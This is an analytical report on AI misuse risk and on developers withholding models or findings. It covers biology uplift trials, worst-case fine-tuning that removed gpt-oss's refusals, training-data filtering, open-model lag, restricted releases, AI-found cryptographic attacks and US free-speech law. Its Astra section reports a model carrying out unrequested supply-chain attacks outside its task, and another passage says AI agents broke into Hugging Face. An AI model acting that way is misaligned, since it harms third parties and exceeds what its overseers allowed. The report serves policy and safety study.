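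The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

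Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a 26% lower chance) to 2.62. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

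AI models do much better on written biology tests than these results suggest, partly because laboratory work requires manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice may not notice. An expert could correct such mistakes and might gain more from the same model. The trial left out obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, so it does not show that any participant could have made a virus independently.

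Hong and colleagues gave participants closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In this respect, participants were in the same position as someone using an open-weight model. Open models have since reached a similar level of general ability. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, while GPT-5, which participants could use only in the last two weeks of the trial, scores 150.0. The trial is therefore a rough guide to what novices could get from open models in spring 2026. It cannot show how much the strongest models of late 2026 would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

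The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers that would welcome a finding of low risk, helped fund the trial and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began, which left them less room to choose a convenient result.

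### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but this is a poor measure of the risk from an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model further to comply with every request and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release the altered model.

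In biology, the altered gpt-oss model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of the company's four tests and one point higher on the fourth. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two scored about the same. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model was about as good as open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, or slightly better. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and released it.

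This study comes closer to meeting the marginal-risk test than a check of refusals does, because it compares the model with both open and closed alternatives. But it compares test scores, and the novice trial gives reason to doubt that such scores predict success in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. On the other hand, an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and only part of the evidence came from outsiders.

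Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in looking only at marginal risk. Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small additions can lead to a dangerous model even if no single release adds much risk. For example, if five releases in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by 10%, the total increase would be 61%. They therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

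### Removing dangerous material from training data

If safeguards added after training are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which automatic filters had removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents.

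The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of threat-related knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred.

That is still a limited amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get, because the research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost its creators more than $200,000. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied, although a person who already has the information needs the model less. No defence in the study withstood the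 strongest combined attack.

The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Filtering may not work as well for a frontier model, which can infer facts missing from its training data. It also doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text.

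OpenAI's results for gpt-oss seem to conflict with these findings. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The most likely explanation is that halving the material leaves many descriptions of the same facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of them. The two groups' models also differed greatly in size, so nobody yet knows how strict a filter a frontier model would need.

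Biologists have tried filtering the training data of models that learn from DNA instead of text. The training data for Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Filtering protects less when people can easily find the excluded data and train the model on it. Black and colleagues reported in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that further training partly restored Evo 2's ability to make predictions about human viruses, although the predictions remained weak.

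### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators measure the lag of open models by the age of the closed models that open models match. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than it. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months when the open model had to have the higher score.

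AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Evaluator and date | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
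| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI summarised its results as open models lagging closed ones by 4 to 7 months. On the long simulated attack, however, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best model of its time. Long attacks require planning as well as technical skill, which may be why open models fall further behind on them. AISI cautions that it had fewer long tests than short ones. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

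The two organisations also found opposite trends. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability had grown from three months to four. They measured different abilities with different methods, so both could be right. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

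Open models may also take longer to match the most recent advances. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and AISI said its results could not predict whether open models would make similar gains. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot AI's new model performed significantly below the latest leading models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 nevertheless beat GLM-5.2.

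### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model's weights delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on who withholds them. If a leading American company published the weights of its best model, attackers would get them several months before they could expect an open model of similar ability. The delay is shorter when the developer is already behind the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 by July 27, so keeping GLM-5.2 closed would have delayed attackers by less than two months. For a longer delay, all the leading open developers, including DeepSeek, would have to withhold their weights, or governments would have to use export rules to stop them from publishing.

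AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. If the lag is five months, an organisation that needs three months to find and fix its weaknesses finishes two months early, but one that needs a year remains exposed for seven months.

Defenders also have to install their fixes quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A published fix can thus help attackers until users receive the update, and an open model makes it cheap to turn the fix into an attack.

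Defences against biological threats usually take longer to put in place. A few months might be enough for companies that sell DNA to improve their screening, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Gaining a short delay is therefore a weaker reason to withhold a model that is dangerous mainly in biology. A strong filter on the training data might be a better reason, if it works on large models, because it could keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights even after release.

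### Research and defence that need open weights

Some safety research cannot be done through a developer's service. AISI's team that studies the inner workings of models needs the weights for part of its work. O'Brien and colleagues needed to alter models directly to test whether their safeguards survived tampering. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them.

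Open models can also help the victims of an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An organisation under attack can run such a model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to another company. A critic quoted in the article replied that attackers move faster than defenders. This single incident does not settle that dispute or show whether a closed model would have worked as well.

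The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be judged against what is already available. A new open model adds to safety research only if scientists could not do the work with an older model or with private access to a closed one. *Deep Ignorance* produced a useful result with models that were weaker than other open models of their size. But scientists may need frontier weights to study abilities that only the largest models have.

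O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models so that others could study the safeguards, but withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

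## AI models and findings that developers withheld

Developers have also withheld whole models, some of a model's functions or a mathematical result. They cited safety, but most also stood to gain customers, publicity or a longer lead over rivals.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but published only a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It also withheld the training code and data. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on November 5.

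OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it set up a profit-making arm in March and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. Lipton's suspicion of hype was therefore plausible, though nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had withheld the model to attract investors. The students at Brown University released their copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, so OpenAI's restriction gave little protection from then on.

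OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version released in May scored 6.07. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that few people had misused the smaller versions, but it does not prove the delay was unnecessary, because the full model had been unavailable for most of that time.

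### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

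Anthropic could still earn money from the model. It offered participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay five times the price of its best public model. The announcement also advertised Anthropic's technology to companies that spend heavily on security. A model that is expensive to run suits a small group of customers, so the limited launch would have made some commercial sense even if the model had not been dangerous.

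Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview was so unusual. The security company AISLE gave small open models the pieces of code containing several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and the models recognised many of them. But finding a flaw in a short extract is much easier than searching a whole program and then building a working attack. Anthropic's claim also had outside support. AISI tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

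The restriction gave defenders little time. AISI saw a comparable jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month. CyberScoop's *five eyes alliance say advanced ai hacking models months away* reported that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said it expected such hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, even if companies restricted them. The US government issued a broad directive against two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A CNN report carried by KEYT called it one of the furthest-reaching actions a government had taken over a model's abilities.

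### GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking functions. It gave the hacking ability behind that rating as its reason. The version it sells to ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

This arrangement cost OpenAI much less than withholding the whole model would have, because subscribers could still use Astra for writing, coding and research. OpenAI also planned to widen access for security professionals through a programme called Daybreak, so it may recover some of the lost sales. OpenAI has not published how much revenue it lost through the refusals.

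The restriction depends on classifiers that block dangerous requests. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, in which a hacker tampers with software that victims then install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

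AISI's result supports OpenAI's claim that the danger was real. It also shows a limit of the restriction, which protects the public from customers who ask for attacks but not from a model that attacks unprompted inside a laboratory. Classifiers can also refuse defenders who need to understand an attack, and OpenAI decides which outside applicants are trustworthy enough to use the full functions. OpenAI did not consider filtering enough for a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved it altogether.

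### DeepSeek's conditions for open weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek had earlier committed itself to publishing all its model weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. On December 3, 2026 it set conditions. Its new document, whose Chinese title means "Summary of the DeepSeek AI systemic risk management policy", covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological threats;
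- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of human control over AI.

DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones separately in every area. A model that trails its rivals overall can therefore still face strict conditions because it is unusually good at hacking. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises the three levels:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the model as a service and publish its weights |
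| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek must check the model against its red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval; before publishing the weights it must also test the model without safeguards and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek must check the model against its red lines and may not publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin |

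A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. If DeepSeek cannot show a margin, it can delay the release, release another version instead or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

A model that DeepSeek has approved for its website or paid service needs separate approval for download. According to Exame (2026), the service's filters are not included in a copy that runs on somebody else's machine, so DeepSeek tests a model intended for download with the filters turned off. A model could therefore be approved for paid access but not for download.

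DeepSeek described the rules as a precaution while regulation remains unsettled worldwide, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*. The company still says that open weights help transparency and research and let users keep control of their data.

Keeping its best model closed could help or hurt DeepSeek's business. Free downloads helped the company compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would lose part of that advantage. But customers who wanted the model would have to pay for DeepSeek's own service. Those who cannot send confidential data to an outside company could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

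The main weakness of the policy is that DeepSeek judges itself. It keeps the record of the safety margin internally, and it acknowledges that its red lines rest on expert judgement in areas where experts disagree. Chinese developers have also rarely published such evidence. Actualno reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

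The levels are also relative, so if a rival publishes a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next one could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. Wallace and colleagues found the same weakness in judging a release only by its marginal risk. The absolute red lines become a condition only at L2. Because open models still trail closed ones by several months, L3 may rarely apply for now.

As of December 4, neither TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) nor Exame had reported that DeepSeek had closed any model under the policy. The policy's first test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model that customers want to download.

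### Toxic molecules from drug-design software

Scientists can also describe a danger and withhold the details. In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Two of them worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes molecules that might become medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the team made the software look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

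The team published the general finding to warn colleagues who had never considered how their software could be misused. To avoid giving anyone instructions, it left out the molecules and the details needed to repeat the work. The team made none of the substances.

The company also had a business reason to keep its software private. The paper brought the company a great deal of attention, but some of it was unflattering because the paper showed that a product like the company's could be dangerous.

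The experiment did not establish how much risk the software adds. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and an attacker still has to obtain ingredients, make the substance and survive the process. Known poisons may already be enough for someone with those skills. The marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues requires a comparison with that baseline, which the team did not make. Publishing the warning also carried a risk, because even a bare idea could help an attacker.

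The researchers judged that the warning was worth that risk. They proposed that developers offer sensitive software through services they can monitor, and that universities teach students about misuse. The list of molecules remains unpublished. Other scientists lost little as a result, because they could understand the warning without it.

### The weakness in HAWK

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problem behind RSA, one of the most widely used methods. No such computer exists yet, but governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the standards that many other countries follow.

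HAWK, a candidate for one of these standards, produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped develop better attacks on HAWK and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a common encryption standard. Anthropic kept the model restricted but published the results, explaining that neither required changes to systems in use. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

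Publication worked well here because almost nobody depended on HAWK, so attackers gained nothing useful. NIST also avoided spending more time on a weak candidate. The result was good advertising for what Anthropic's restricted model could do, but cryptographers could check the mathematics without access to the model.

Claude took about a week to develop the attack on the weakened AES, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A laboratory may therefore have good reason to delay publishing even a harmless result, because nobody yet knows whether it is true.

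In November, Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, asked AI laboratories to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. He also wanted the laboratories to publish failed attacks. A powerful model's failure to break a cryptographic method is some evidence that the method is secure, but outsiders now hear mostly about successful attacks.

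### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic handled its next result more cautiously. It shared the findings privately with several cryptographers on November 16 and published them as four papers on November 30, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The US government also received drafts. The findings came from a Claude model that Anthropic did not release.

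The papers concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra structure that makes the calculations faster. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to solve some of the underlying problems. The method has an advantage only on problems far larger than those in real systems. Breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Existing attacks are impractical too, but they need far less computing.

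The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra structure. Anthropic said it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices but still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest methods available.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group provided the outside assessment. Its 21 cryptographers had formed the independent group to review possible breaks and advise on how to disclose them, and several had seen the findings in advance. On the day of publication, the group confirmed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods. Stopping would leave organisations with RSA and similar methods, which a quantum computer could break much more easily. The group also expected researchers to improve the new attack.

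Members take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The group has no legal power and can review only what a laboratory chooses to show it. Even so, its statement gave the public a prompt judgement that Anthropic could not supply itself, from specialists with their own reputations at stake.

By then two weeks of rumours had done some harm. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, had mentioned such rumours on his blog without endorsing them, and Elon Musk replied to a post about RSA that he had heard the same from a few people. On November 29 an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's new website, and many readers took his post for an announcement before he explained that it was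 not one.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, told the public before publication that the result did not affect major cryptocurrencies. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show" because the laboratories stayed silent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Others suspected hype. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and a rumour that its model could break encryption brought it worldwide attention.

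Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, defends the delay and blames the commentators who would not wait for the papers. She sees the review group as evidence that coordination worked, although its sudden appearance helped to start the panic. Her defence is convincing about the mathematics, which needed checking. But Anthropic could have said earlier, without helping attackers, that RSA was unaffected.

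Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, concluded from the published papers that researchers urgently needed alternative mathematical foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data. They could start work on these because Anthropic had named the methods its result affected.

### The discoveries behind the US warnings

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that several AI companies had told the government about further findings affecting cryptographic systems already in use. It called the findings "a significant threat" but did not describe them. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies responsible for cybersecurity wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

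The two statements can both be true. A weakness could be serious for a few systems now, or for many in several years, without being both immediate and widespread. Spies also collect encrypted messages today in the hope of reading them later, so a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years is already at risk from an attack that becomes practical in 10.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others supported the warning and urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details yet, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. His statement is better evidence than a rumour because he put his name to it, but Cloudflare sells internet security services and can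 benefit when customers feel they must act quickly.

Officials have not identified the companies or the algorithms. They also have not said whether the discoveries go beyond those already published, according to *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. The NSA left the lattice standards unchanged and told organisations to move to them, which would be a strange response if it knew of a practical attack on lattices. Some cryptographers concluded that at least one important discovery remained secret.

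That is a reasonable inference, but the timing of the warning has possible explanations other than a secret discovery. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that a rule requiring new national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods takes effect on January 1, 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that on November 23 researchers published a paper on how AI could make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient.

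The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. This claim comes only from the press. If it is true, OpenAI has gone beyond delaying publication and restricted what its researchers may study. The company would then have fewer dangerous secrets for a thief to steal, but it might also learn of a weakness later than a hostile government did.

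Buterin called for the affected algorithms to be named. Operators of banks and payment systems need this information to decide what to replace first. The NSA's guidance lists several methods that operators of classified and military networks should remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them. The list is therefore of little help to operators who cannot replace everything at once.

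Supporters of silence argue that even naming the method would show attackers where to look. A capable government that knew a weakness existed could put its own mathematicians and AI models to work on that one method. Flerov drew a similar conclusion in 1942 from the absence of physics papers alone.

However, developers cannot withhold a finding until every system is safe. A browser maker can release a fix within weeks, but US agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Another laboratory could find the same result long before then. Someone could also steal it, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable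 to hackers. A delay is therefore most useful for protecting the most important systems. After that, developers should name what is vulnerable, even if they keep the method of attack secret.

As of December 4, no company or agency had published the discoveries. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the secrecy protects vulnerable systems or mainly spares officials and companies awkward questions.

### Signs of a credible safety reason

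A safety reason for withholding a model is most credible when someone with no stake in the launch has confirmed the danger, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. No body like AISI existed in 2019 to test GPT-2 before the headlines appeared, which is one reason the argument over hype lasted so long.

A restriction is also more credible when it covers the dangerous part and little else. The drug-design team published its warning but left out the molecules. OpenAI blocked Astra's hacking functions and let customers use the rest, although this was the most profitable choice.

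Selling a restricted model to chosen customers is harder to judge. Some exceptions serve safety, because defenders cannot use a model that is withheld from everyone. Access should then go to whoever maintains the most important software, including volunteers who cannot pay. If a developer gave access to its investors and largest customers but refused equally careful competitors, the restriction would look more like a sales strategy.

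A developer should also be able to say what would end the restriction. In responsible disclosure, for example, researchers can publish a flaw once it is fixed. DeepSeek's condition, a "sufficient" safety margin, is less clear because DeepSeek alone decides when a model has one. The agencies behind the December warnings have given no condition, but they could set a date to review the secrecy without revealing what they know.

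Publicity-seeking is easiest to recognise when a company advertises a danger but gives nobody the means to check it. A laboratory with a dangerous result can avoid this by staying quiet until reviewers have finished, and by correcting false rumours when it can do so safely. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld paper, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can learn anything useful about the contents from the code, but once the paper is published, anyone can confirm that the laboratory had written it by the date it claimed.

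## What the law allows governments to restrict

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves which models and findings to withhold. A government would need legal authority to order a company to withhold them, and in the United States the order would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The amendment restricts the government but not private employers, so Google can stop its own scientists from publishing a paper that a federal agency might have no power to suppress.

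### Prior restraint and the "born secret" rule

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. American courts distrust it more than punishment after publication, because the public never gets to judge the speech. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court ruled against the government even though the documents were classified. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

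In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect an order against publishing AI research to face that standard. They revised the study in December 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict controls on AI, supervised the project. According to Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute calls the work a starting point and says it is outside the supervising team's expertise.

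The closest American precedent for secret research is the Atomic Energy Act. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that information this destructive could endanger life, and with it free speech. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

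So no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The case is some evidence that a judge will accept a prior restraint when the feared harm is catastrophic. But the restraint lasted only about six months, because the order could not stop other people from working out the same secret.

### Research papers

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment clearly protects research publications. Congress could pass an AI version of the born-secret rule, but to stop an author determined to publish a paper labeled secret, the government would still have to go to court and present hard evidence about that particular paper. If it instead brought criminal charges after publication, prosecutors might have to reveal more secrets at trial to prove that the published one mattered.

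In 1979 the government could point to bombs that it had tested. It would struggle to show the danger of a paper on a better way to train models, because that danger depends on what other people later build. It would have an easier case against a paper with working instructions for breaking a payment system's encryption. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 proved that AI agents can do real damage, but the government would still have to trace such damage to the publication it wanted to stop.

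Mark and Scher think that research in a company may get somewhat less protection than research in a university. The two would be hard to separate when academics and company scientists write a paper together.

The government has more control over work it pays for. It can classify research by its own staff and contractors, or make funding conditional on safety rules, as it has done in biology. Officials can also ask researchers to stay silent, which is not a restraint if they are free to refuse. But the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. An AI company that depends on government contracts and export licences may find it hard to tell whether a request is a threat.

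### Computer code

In the 1990s, when the United States controlled strong encryption as a weapon, courts first had to decide whether software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share either the program or the paper that described it. He sued and won in a district court. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then ruled for him two to one.

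Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the appeal ruling in Bernstein's favor was narrow and covered only source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The two judges in the majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly excluded object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before they ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have adopted much of its reasoning.

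Governments can restrict code for what it does, even when it is protected as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that source code is speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which prosecutors charged an engineer with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. The engineer argued that "code is speech," but the court let the prosecution continue.

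These results depend on which of two levels of review applies. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because it requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. If the law is aimed at something else, such as what a program does, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms used to train AI, because engineers write, read and discuss them. But a rule that restricted training code because of what the code can do would have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny.

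### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein thinks that model weights, unlike source code, are not speech. Anyone who knows a little Python can read the source code of a small model, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. People use weights to make a machine act, much as they use object code. He grants that studying a model can teach people something, but so can studying any object. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

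Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights are data and only the algorithms that process them are instructions. In a language model, the data represent a vast collection of human speech that the developer has selected and weighted. People can't read the weights directly, but they can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and the law still protects the music. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when algorithms do much of the compiling. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's, so the choice of data conveys a point of view.

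The comparison with the disc is the weakest part of this argument. Unlike a disc, which plays the same song each time, a model produces text that its developer never chose. Salib similarly argues that a model may produce outputs that neither its creator nor its user conceived or endorsed. Paradis concedes that models transform their source material far more than a disc does, but answers that the Supreme Court has never required protected expression to carry a distinct idea. He limits his claim to language models, so it would not cover a model such as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA.

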